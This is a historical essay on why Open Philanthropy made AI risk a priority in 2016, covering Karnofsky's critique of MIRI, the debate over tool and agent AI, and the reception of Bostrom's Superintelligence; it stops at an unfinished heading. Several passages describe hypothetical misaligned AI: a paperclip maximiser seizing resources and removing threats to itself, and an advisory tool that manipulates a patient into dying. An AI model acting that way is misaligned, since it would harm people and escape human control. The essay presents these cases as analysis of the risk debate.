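# Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to make AI risk a top priority, and the writings behind it

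## What did Open Philanthropy decide in 2016, and who decided it?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016 and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. On 6 May that year its director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that risks from advanced artificial intelligence would be a major priority and would take more senior staff time than the funder's other causes.

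Four years earlier, Karnofsky had published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the same risks. In the years between, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* (2014), machine learning advanced quickly, and Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in the field. A few weeks after the announcement, a group of AI researchers published the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Karnofsky added a link to it in his post. To judge how much any of these influenced the decision, we need to know who made it, by what rules, and what exactly they decided.

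### The funder and its money

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities backed by strong evidence. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider giving opportunities in any sector. That year GiveWell also met Tuna and Moskovitz, who had a new foundation called Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, reported that the two donors meant to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes, and that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. Each organisation kept full authority over its own resources. By then Tuna had joined GiveWell's board.

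In August 2014 the joint project took the name Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "Open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. The project was then only a brand, and its staff worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became a separate organisation on 1 June 2017, more than a year after the AI announcement (Karnofsky 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). In spring 2016, Open Philanthropy was therefore a small team, still legally part of GiveWell, that advised on where two people's fortune should go.

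Strictly speaking, Open Philanthropy recommended grants rather than making them. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016) that since mid-2015 most of the money had come from a donor-advised fund, an account at a host organisation that has the final legal say over grants. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article in the philanthropy press, more bluntly described a funder "anchored by the wealth" of Moskovitz and Tuna.

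### How it chose causes

Open Philanthropy picked causes by three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing), and tractability (how much useful work is possible). Earlier posts refer to neglectedness by its opposite, "crowdedness". Staff looked at many areas briefly, studied the promising ones in more depth, and then settled on focus areas, meaning causes to which the funder commits staff and money. They used the criteria only to choose focus areas. Within a focus area, according to Toner, decisions rested on the informal judgment of someone who knew the field well.

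A cause often scores well on some criteria and badly on others. In 2014 Alexander Berger, a senior member of staff, applied the criteria to global catastrophic risks, meaning risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course. These scored well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability, because nobody has much practice at preventing such events and a funder would struggle to know whether it was helping. Berger judged in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that the strengths outweighed the weakness.

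He also gave a reason to look at new technologies before asteroids and volcanoes. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. Since humanity did last roughly that long, the natural risk is probably lower. Berger noted that this inference may be biased because only survivors can make it, but data on particular natural hazards also suggested a lower risk. Humanity has no such record with technologies that are decades old or not yet built.

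Open Philanthropy was also willing to accept a high risk of failure for a chance of a large success, as Karnofsky explained in *Hits-Based Giving*, a post of 4 April 2016. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He counted them as equally good, since both prevent 500 deaths in expectation. He suspected that the best philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and he cited the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution. Coefficient Giving still describes its approach in these terms.

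In the same post, Karnofsky explained why a few individuals had so much say. He argued that a compromise among many people with different views will probably be defensible and reasonable but is unlikely to be extraordinary. Unusual bets, he thought, tend to come from one person who has thought about a subject for a long time and cannot convey all of that thinking to others. He therefore wanted as few people as possible to set strategy. Both he and Tuna formally had to approve every grant recommendation, but the long-term aim was to leave most of the judgment to whichever staff member knew a cause best. Toner described the quotas that the funder was using by March 2017 to give programme officers this discretion. Senior staff had to understand and agree with at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more,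 and up to 10% needed neither.

A rule that lets a few people act on judgments they cannot fully explain will also protect their mistakes from scrutiny. Karnofsky conceded that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they would be right. He did not expect to justify every decision in writing, and he had deliberately separated deciding from explaining. Staff argued for a grant in an internal document, and other staff prepared the public version once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Open Philanthropy's public posts were therefore usually written after the decisions they explain, which matters to anyone reconstructing a decision from them.

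### What Karnofsky announced

On 29 April, a week before the 6 May announcement, Karnofsky (2016) had already written in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI risk would be "a major priority for 2016". Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for the cause, would work on it full-time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior generalist, would also give it significant time, because Karnofsky thought the work would need more than one specialist could provide.

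This was a large commitment for such a small team. At the start of 2015, six people, including Karnofsky and Tuna, spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy, and that number had roughly doubled since. Criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare each had one specialist, with support from Berger, while AI got a specialist and a large part of the director's time that year. Karnofsky expected "major opportunity costs", with less capacity to choose other causes and slower progress on cost-effectiveness estimates. He set no goal for scientific research in 2016, partly because the senior generalists would be busy with AI.

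Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants in each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he gave no figure for AI. He wrote that large AI grants were possible but that the main goal was to lay the groundwork for later ones.

Karnofsky gave the reasons in a post of 6 May, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and "reasonable" on tractability. He called the decision a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was placing on its other focus areas that year. It was committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. By default he preferred causes with grants ready to make and little demand on staff, and AI had neither advantage. He promised a formal review in about a year. He did not claim that AI was the most important problem in the world, or that Open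 Philanthropy would spend most of its money on it.

Karnofsky wrote *Hits-Based Giving*, the plan and the announcement, and the announcement is mostly in the first person. He called his views "fairly representative, but not perfectly representative" of those of other staff working on the cause. Later that year he wrote a long memoir of his change of mind, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He justified publishing something so personal by explaining that the funder had designed its process to give key individuals, himself included, "major weight". Tuna shared the power to approve grants, and she and Moskovitz presumably had some say in where their advisers' time went, but neither spring post on AI describes their part in the ranking or their reasons. The documents cover Karnofsky's change of mind in fair detail but contain very little about the donors.

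### Three decisions

What looks like one decision about AI was three, spread over more than two years. Open Philanthropy began to investigate the subject in 2014, came to treat it as a priority cause in 2015, and put it at the top for senior staff time in 2016. These are the main documents:

- June 2014: Berger's post on global catastrophic risks, with a dissenting note by Karnofsky
- 30 October 2014: Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*
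- March 2015: Open Philanthropy's update on global catastrophic risks
- August 2015: GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*
- 17 September 2015: Karnofsky's *Open Philanthropy Project Update*
- 4 April 2016: *Hits-Based Giving*
- 29 April 2016: the plan for the year
- 6 May 2016: the announcement
- September 2016: Karnofsky's memoir

Open Philanthropy says the investigation began in January 2014 as a "shallow" one, its term for a brief look that helps it decide whether to go further. Staff already knew the arguments for worrying about AI and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with them. The resulting background study was Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which has the same main title as the May post. It lists conversations that winter and spring with the computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell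 and Tom Dietterich.

By June the staff disagreed. Berger placed AI third among the risks he would choose to work on, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), and was not confident that it deserved even third place. Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he found the cause more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He guessed that researchers' inactivity did not come from a well-founded confidence that nothing needed doing, and he hoped to make the cause a priority if that guess held up. In October Karnofsky reported that AI was still only a potential contender. Karnofsky's note is good evidence of who decided, because it shows that he favored the cause more than a senior colleague did almost two years before the announcement.

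The 2015 decision is harder to date because accounts written that year conflict. In January the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, held a conference on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. In March Open Philanthropy called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment", but ranked biosecurity first. It put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, partly because Musk's gift might already have filled the funding gap. In August GiveWell wrote that the March update had identified AI risk as a "priority cause", but in September Karnofsky wrote that in March "we hadn't determined how to prioritize this cause".

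Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Most likely, AI was on the list of priorities in March without a settled rank, and rose over the summer while staff worked on a grant of about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute. By September, the two top priorities in global catastrophic risks were further work on AI and the search for a biosecurity specialist. Karnofsky had also changed his mind about staffing. In March he had thought the field too small to occupy a full-time specialist, but by September it was growing quickly, and Open Philanthropy had hired a contractor, Dewey, to survey it.

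The 2016 ranking also depended on how soon transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote that if he had seen only a negligible chance of it within 20 years, he would still have kept AI risk as a focus area but would not have ranked it so high. Whatever changed his view of timing therefore matters much more to the 2016 ranking than to the earlier choice to work on AI at all.

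### Four tests of influence

Claims that a book or paper "led to" a decision are easy to make. Four questions help test them: did the text come first, does the decision-maker name it, would the decision have differed without it, and did its content influence the decision, or did its reception?

Publication dates can help rule out a text as an influence on a decision, but people also see drafts and talk to authors before publication. Karnofsky, for example, skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release. The May post now links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in its passage on technical work, but a label beside the link shows that Karnofsky added it on 24 June, seven weeks after the announcement, so the link isn't evidence that he relied on the paper. Each of the three decisions also has its own cutoff date. Bostrom's book came out too late for its publication to have prompted the investigation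 of January 2014, but well before the later decisions.

If Karnofsky names a source as an influence, that is better evidence that it influenced him than its date is, and he names unusually many. But his fullest account is a retrospective from September 2016, when he already knew the outcome, and people remember respectable reasons more readily than awkward ones. If he doesn't mention a source, that is even weaker evidence that it had no influence, because he said in the May post that he could not share all the important inputs to his thinking about timing.

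We can't observe what would have happened in 2014 without a given book, so we have to rely on indirect evidence. The most useful kind is a record of where someone's views were already heading, such as Karnofsky's note of June 2014. Any text that reached him later should be credited only with the change in his views after that note, which was smaller than the change since 2012.

A book can influence readers through other people's responses to it, as well as through its arguments. Karnofsky's scepticism in 2012 had relied heavily on how few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments. Someone who reasons that way may give more weight to a book's reviews than to its arguments.

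## Why did MIRI's early writing fail to persuade Holden Karnofsky?

Karnofsky had known the arguments about AI risk for more than six years before Open Philanthropy began to investigate them. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he started meeting people with unusual ideas about how to do the most good, including Michael Vassar, who was MIRI's president by 2010, and Carl Shulman, who also came to work there. They told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, and about the value alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it.

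Most of what Karnofsky read at the time was not about AI. He associated these people with two blogs, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, where Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on how to reason well. Karnofsky read the vast majority of them and enjoyed them. He liked that the bloggers spelled out their reasons and preferred hard argument to politeness. In his 2016 memoir for Open Philanthropy, he recalled seeing this preference of his as a possible weakness, because he and the bloggers might both overrate any argument made in a certain kind of language. He tried instead to become more like people who had visibly achieved things.

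Karnofsky accepted the core of MIRI's case almost at once, but he did not accept that MIRI's work would reduce the danger from AI, or that somebody with his limited knowledge should bet on it. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible to him in principle, he thought it could change society as much as anything in history, and he saw no reason to assume it would share human values. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote of "enormous risks and upsides" and called it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. The following February he told MIRI's staff, "I do agree with many of your most controversial views" (interview notes, Karnofsky 2011).

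His new acquaintances also pointed him to "Astronomical Waste", an essay by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if humanity spreads into space, the number of future lives is so large that lowering the risk of losing them outweighs everything else a utilitarian could do. Even without space travel, there would be 10^16 future lives if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, for a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives in expectation. Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, who usually concluded that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

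Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" never persuaded Karnofsky. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) saw no obvious flaw in its reasoning but refused to let speculation about a distant future dominate his decisions. He also rejected the step from caring about the future to working on catastrophes. He thought the people who developed the steam engine did a great deal for later generations without any theory about where the most value lay. Yudkowsky and a colleague had by then told him that Bostrom never meant to make that step, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that leaves humanity far short of its potential, including stagnation. Karnofsky published this in July 2014, a month after he wrote that he hoped to make AI a priority, so his interest in AI did not come from "Astronomical Waste".

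### Tools and agents

Karnofsky put more effort into MIRI from 2011, partly because GiveWell was starting to consider causes outside its usual range and because readers kept asking him about it. This led to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (MIRI's name at the time), which he posted on Less Wrong on 11 May 2012. Tuna, Nick Beckstead and the AI researcher Dario Amodei were among those who commented on a draft, but Karnofsky warned readers not to assume they agreed with it.

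He found no concise statement of MIRI's position, so he wrote one himself. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will act to get the highest score.
3. It will be too powerful for humans to stop.
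4. Most possible utility functions clash with what humans value, so without great care the system will wipe out humanity or do worse.
5. Somebody must therefore work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one that fits what humans want.

Karnofsky mainly disputed the second step. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he does without pursuing any goal. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. He called such a program a tool. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can build a program that only calculates.

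Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect AGI to work that way too. He argued that a very intelligent tool would have no motive to deceive its users, who could ask it to help design a safe agent. Its help would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He therefore accused MIRI of wasting money and, by preparing for agents and ignoring tools, promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

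Karnofsky had already rejected several answers to his argument. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code and so becomes an agent. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. Others said that a tool would need to act in order to gather data, but he thought it could work with the data it had and recommend gathering more. Still others said that some people would build agents anyway, to gain power. He replied that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply MIRI's theory either, so the remedy was security against such people.

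Karnofsky had two further objections, both to the theory itself. First, he thought that if MIRI built an agent it believed to be Friendly, the chance of a catastrophe would be above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. The designers might have chosen the wrong values, written the right ones down wrongly, or given the system a faulty picture of the world, and they would find out only after switching it on. Second, he put at over 90% the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant, because people knew so little about how AI would develop. For example, specialised AI might transform the world first, or any AGI that worked well might have friendliness built in. In an exchange with a MIRI donor (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), he had compared some of MIRI's work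 to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He offered no calculation for either figure, and they look like strong hunches.

In the post, Karnofsky also listed the doubts that other people usually raised: that AGI might be far off, that it might not be so powerful, and that it might prefer to negotiate with humans. He conceded that he would have found MIRI's case strong if those had been the only objections. His disagreement with MIRI therefore depended heavily on the difference between tools and agents.

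### Pascal's Mugging

Many of MIRI's supporters said that even if the arguments were weak and the staff unimpressive, the goal was so important that a tiny chance of success justified the money. Karnofsky called this Pascal's Mugging, a term coined by Yudkowsky. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but someone who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes will pay, because the stranger can always name a bigger number.

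Karnofsky's objection was narrower than a dislike of small probabilities. He discussed it in the comments on his 2010 post with Beckstead, who later became his colleague. Beckstead pointed out that a single vote in some swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks people who vote in important elections are falling for Pascal's mugging. He argued that an effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by 1% should be just as reasonable. The expected reduction would be one part in a billion, which Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve.

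Karnofsky replied that he would gladly pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He had no such number for the existential risk projects he had discussed, only a sense that they were very unlikely to succeed. Beckstead answered that people can often be sure a probability exceeds some low figure without knowing what it is, which seems right. Karnofsky then said that he could not comfortably put MIRI's chance of success above any threshold, because he found the arguments "very uncompelling". His Pascal's Mugging objection therefore depended on his low opinion of MIRI's reasoning and added little to it.

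He also gave a statistical reason on GiveWell's blog in August 2011. He argued that the rougher an estimate is, the more one should adjust it towards what such projects usually achieve. Suppose projects achieve 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone values a new one at X with a standard error also equal to X. If project results and estimation errors both follow bell curves, the best guess is X/(1 + X²). That gives 0.5 for a claim of 1 and only about 0.1 for a claim of 10, so on these assumptions the project with the larger claim should be rated lower.

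When Karnofsky raised this point in February 2011, MIRI's staff agreed with him: "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected the argument too, as Karnofsky acknowledged in 2012. MIRI thought its chance of making a large difference was not tiny. For some time Karnofsky had nevertheless believed that this argument was his main disagreement with most MIRI supporters. Their reliance on it also counted against MIRI in his eyes, because he had the impression that most of them shared his doubts about its plans and abilities.

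### Why the experts' silence mattered

Much of the 2012 post is about MIRI as an organisation. MIRI's staff and supporters believed they had unusual insight into rationality, and Karnofsky wanted to see what they had achieved with it. He wrote that Yudkowsky's essays weren't evidence of this insight, just as enjoyable essays about basketball wouldn't show that their author could play. He mentioned the theft of $118,803 from MIRI in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He also noted that Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the famous people supporters cited, had never endorsed MIRI's specific views on record, and that their public remarks suggested they disagreed.

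Karnofsky told MIRI's staff in 2011 that patents, publications or commercial products would impress him. He argued that if they had rare insight into AI, they should be able to build something harmless and useful, such as speech recognition or translation software. They answered that publishing techniques useful for building AGI might speed up the development they feared. That reason is coherent, but it also excused MIRI from a test that outsiders could have judged. Another problem was that MIRI was spending about $500,000 a year and its staff said they had no immediate plans for more money.

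Karnofsky could follow MIRI's arguments, but he cared a lot about who endorsed them because he didn't trust his own judgment of them. In the 2011 interview he said that his intuitions about MIRI's work hardly mattered, because he knew so little about AI research. He looked instead at what people who should know more thought of it. The famous ones mostly ignored MIRI, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed with it for the same reasons he did.

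In 2016, Karnofsky recalled assuming that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of qualified experts covers it. MIRI's staff did not look like those experts to him. If the real experts didn't endorse MIRI, he thought the most likely explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to state them. He interpreted the widespread view that MIRI's ideas were "wacky" in the same way. This account is retrospective, but the interview shows that he was already reasoning this way in 2011.

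Until about the middle of 2011, Karnofsky didn't press his own point about tools because he assumed that better-qualified people had better objections. Then he tried the idea on friends in technical fields outside MIRI's circle, and they often found it intuitive. He came to suspect that it was the counterargument the experts had had in mind all along.

Experts' silence about an argument does suggest that they haven't studied it and been convinced, but it can't show whether they found a flaw or never looked. Somebody has to ask them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had done roughly that. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky in the 2011 interview that Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found none, and had become a donor. This was second-hand evidence from a short search by someone who had been persuaded, but it counted against the idea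 that experts had a good rebuttal they hadn't published. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. They talked that year, and Karnofsky used the exchange to develop the idea of tools. He concluded that most researchers had never engaged with the question only after he had moved to San Francisco and met more people in the field.

### What the replies answered

MIRI conceded the organisational criticisms almost completely. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director shortly before Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, had read a draft and agreed that the complaints about past competence were correct. He wrote in the comments that a donor database, expense tracking and basic management all came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that lack of money was not what had stopped MIRI from adopting many of them. When he phoned MIRI's advisers,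 most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Karnofsky counted this candour in MIRI's favour, but it did not provide the achievement he had asked for.

Muehlhauser said that, to his knowledge, MIRI had not tried very hard to get endorsements. This should have weakened Karnofsky's inference considerably, because if MIRI had seldom put its case to the experts, their silence was little evidence about whether the case was sound.

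In his tool argument, Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program that scores every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky himself replied that real planning software can't do that. He argued that even Google Maps does not check every route, and that a system facing harder problems would have to search selectively, so its advice would depend on how it searched as well as on the values it was given.

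Reporting the result is no simpler. If a chess computer recommends a move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions that no human can read. If the designers therefore tell the program to choose plans that its user will understand and accept, it has to model the user and select whatever produces that reaction, which means it is optimising its effect on a human being. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program predicts certain death. The patient gives up and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

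Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the normal form of software. He argued that computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, all without waiting for human approval, and that people notice the few programs that do wait. He denied that MIRI had been negligent in overlooking tools, since AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not regarded them as the obvious solution, and the leading textbook did not propose them in its pages on AI risk. This last point weakened Karnofsky's argument more than Yudkowsky claimed, because if the idea of tools explained why experts ignored MIRI, some of them should have mentioned it.

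Yudkowsky showed that a tool is not safe just because it only gives advice, and that making one safe would take much the same expertise as making a safe agent. He did not show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and in the comments he said he was not denying that there was some difference in safety. Karnofsky was also unconvinced by Yudkowsky's example of the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought that programmers regularly find ways to make complicated software understandable to its users, and guessed that even the makers of this entry had good ways to see why it recommended what it did.

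Muehlhauser added an argument from incentives: because agents are powerful, the seventh team could still build one even if the first six were careful enough to build only tools. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, developed this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first posted in September 2016, after Open Philanthropy had made its decision. Branwen argued that a system that must wait for a human to approve each step is slower and less useful than one that acts, and that a system that can choose its own data and experiments also learns better. Karnofsky's answer about reckless people who want power doesn't address this argument, because ordinary companies that want a better product also have a reason to build agents. Developers have since deliberately built agents for this reason, so Karnofsky was wrong about whether AI would stay in tool mode.

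Karnofsky later came to doubt his objection, though he did not credit the replies to it. In his memoir he said he had always recognised that agents might be easier to build than tools and that AI systems might be hard to inspect, but had thought both unlikely. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, changed his mind. Even so, his team's 2015 background study described it as uncertain whether advanced AI would function as an agent.

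Karnofsky's objections to Friendliness theory held up better. Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI would be extremely hard to build and argued that the 90% figure mattered only if tools offered a safer route. Karnofsky answered that there might be other safer routes nobody had thought of yet. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that 100 careful experts would fail, and he never got a worked-out answer. Karnofsky had also argued that MIRI's theory would become irrelevant. MIRI replied that it was not committed to one theory and wanted to train specialists who would work on whatever the problem turned out to require. This met the objection, but Karnofsky said that while he could judge a group with a narrow task by its results, a group with so broad a mission had to be impressive in general, and he still didn't find MIRI impressive enough.

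### How far the writing got

Karnofsky did not recommend MIRI after the exchange, but in the same post he called reducing global catastrophic risks a "relatively high-potential" cause and said it was on the agenda of GiveWell Labs. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put money in a fund earmarked for it until better organisations emerged.

MIRI's writing had helped bring him that far by giving him the basic argument, which he never disputed, and by attracting readers who also followed GiveWell. Those readers asked him about MIRI so often that he felt he owed them a public explanation. Without the blogs, he might well have had no reason to study AI risk in 2011 and 2012, years before most funders had heard of it.

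MIRI's writing failed to persuade Karnofsky largely because he doubted its authors' standing. He also objected to some of the reasoning itself, and he had found a real gap in what MIRI had published about agents. But he had held that point back for years because the authors' lack of standing seemed more important to him, and no essay by the same people could change that. At the end of the post, he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response and added that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his views. By September, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had both published long replies. The endorsements came two years later, in response to a different author's work.

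## How much did the book Superintelligence change his mind?

Karnofsky credited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a large part in his change of mind, mostly because of how other people received it. He described that change twice in September 2016. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a short blog post, lists the book's reception among several causes, along with getting to know AI researchers and hearing reports from a conference. In his long memoir for Open Philanthropy he ranked it higher, writing that "the most dramatic update" came from the book's publication "and the general reaction to it".

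*Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's view of why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments about value alignment. In 2012 he had assumed that the experts had a strong rebuttal but had not bothered to publish it. The book was a good test of that assumption because it made the same case prominently, which gave the experts a reason to respond.

### An argument he already knew

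Bostrom's central argument starts from the possibility that machines, once they match people at most intellectual work, will soon far surpass them. He thought this transition was more likely to be fast or medium-paced than slow. The first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead over all rivals and shape the future alone. Its goals need not be ones people would admire, because intelligence does not bring benevolence, and it is technically much easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Yet a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. Humans could be a threat, and they and the things they live on are made of matter the machine could use. In one of Bostrom's simplified examples, a system managing a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips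 as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Even if such a system understood what its owners meant, it would still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

Little of this was new to Karnofsky, whose 2012 summary of MIRI's position had covered nearly the same steps. He skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, "though more clearly and carefully stated". In a background study published in August 2015, Karnofsky's team credited two of their supporting arguments to Yudkowsky and Bostrom together. One was that humans came to dominate other species largely through intelligence. The other was that evolution had little time to improve on the intelligence of our hominid ancestors, so a gain that is small on some absolute scale may have enormous effects. The team referred readers to a 2013 text by Yudkowsky for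 the details.

Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book. Since he had judged MIRI's case largely by who endorsed it, a clearer statement of the same case gave him no strong reason to change his mind. The clarity may have mattered indirectly, by giving researchers a version they were willing to read. Bostrom's position as an Oxford professor or the progress in machine learning since 2012 may also have mattered. Karnofsky did not try to explain why Bostrom succeeded where MIRI had failed, and the three explanations are hard to separate.

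### What he believed before publication

Oxford University Press published the book in Britain at the start of July 2014. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* for the journal *Futures*, which received the manuscript on 4 September. Open Philanthropy had been investigating AI since January.

Karnofsky's June 2014 note, in which he guessed why researchers were inactive, was also written before the book was published. The note appears in a post under Berger's name, but Karnofsky signed it, so he was right to claim it as his own in the memoir. Readers were already commenting on Berger's post by 26 June. Karnofsky doesn't say when he read the book, so he may have skimmed it by then, and the note could reflect its contents, though not its reception.

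He also wrote in that note that he considered the stakes large enough to justify work on AI, even if that work had a fairly low probability of making a difference. He wanted full-time, reasonably well-funded efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and he believed that none existed.

By the time Karnofsky wrote this, his staff had interviewed three senior computer scientists without him. Berger spoke to all three, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who advised Open Philanthropy, joined him for two of the conversations.

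Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He considered computer viruses and the handling of private data more serious. He said researchers had few incentives to build a system that threatened society. But he could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run if systems grew too complicated to understand.

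Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he pointed out that most intelligent systems soon run out of memory. One learning assistant from a military-funded project he had worked on filled its disks in about a week. But he favoured research on limits to machine autonomy and said he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings on AI safety.

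These were reasons for doubt, but neither man came close to the strong rebuttal Karnofsky had imagined in 2012. The point about memory concerned the systems of the day, not what later ones could do. Mitchell's point about timing was more serious because it implied that preparation could wait, but it was his judgment rather than the result of a study.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, explained his colleagues' silence about AI risk in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that many of them associated the subject with science fiction and people who lacked technical credentials, and some took any talk of danger as an attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems, and nobody had a technical framework for studying this one. A panel of the field's main scientific association had considered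 the risks a few years earlier and, as Russell remembered it, concluded that the technology was too distant to be a present concern. Dietterich, a member of the panel, found the meeting interesting but said it produced few concrete results.

Berger had learned much of the answer to Karnofsky's question from interviews before the book was published. The experts had looked at the subject briefly and set it aside. The evidence for this was thin, though enough for a guess. It came from three people, one of whom sat on the advisory board of a new Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

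### What surprised him

Karnofsky wrote that the book's reception surprised him "greatly". He listed these surprises:

- The book attracted a great deal of positive attention, some of it from public figures.
- At least one mainstream AI researcher, Russell, agreed that there was a value alignment problem.
- The criticisms he saw, including those from AI researchers, did not persuade him.
- He saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools and agents.
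- Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

Some of this had begun before the book appeared. In June Berger had noted "increasing attention from some highly credentialed people", and he named Russell as someone who wanted action. In February Russell had told Berger and Steinhardt that nobody knew how to write a utility function that would never lead to unacceptable decisions. Training a system by reward would not solve this, because somebody must still define when the system earns the reward. Russell also cited Bostrom's paperclip example, which is older than the book.

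After publication, Russell said so in public. In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited replies. The talk responded to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the editor's introduction mentioned Bostrom's book as part of the background. Russell replied that the danger did not depend on machines becoming conscious or evil. Suppose a system can affect n things, but its objective depends on only k of them. The other n − k don't affect its score, so it will often push them to extreme values when that helps with the k that do. If people care about one of those neglected things, the highest-scoring solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

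Karnofsky's last surprise is the most relevant to his question, because people who have never heard an argument can't be withholding a considered rebuttal to it. His evidence came second-hand from an unknown number of friends, but it fits what Russell had said in February.

### Were the criticisms really weak?

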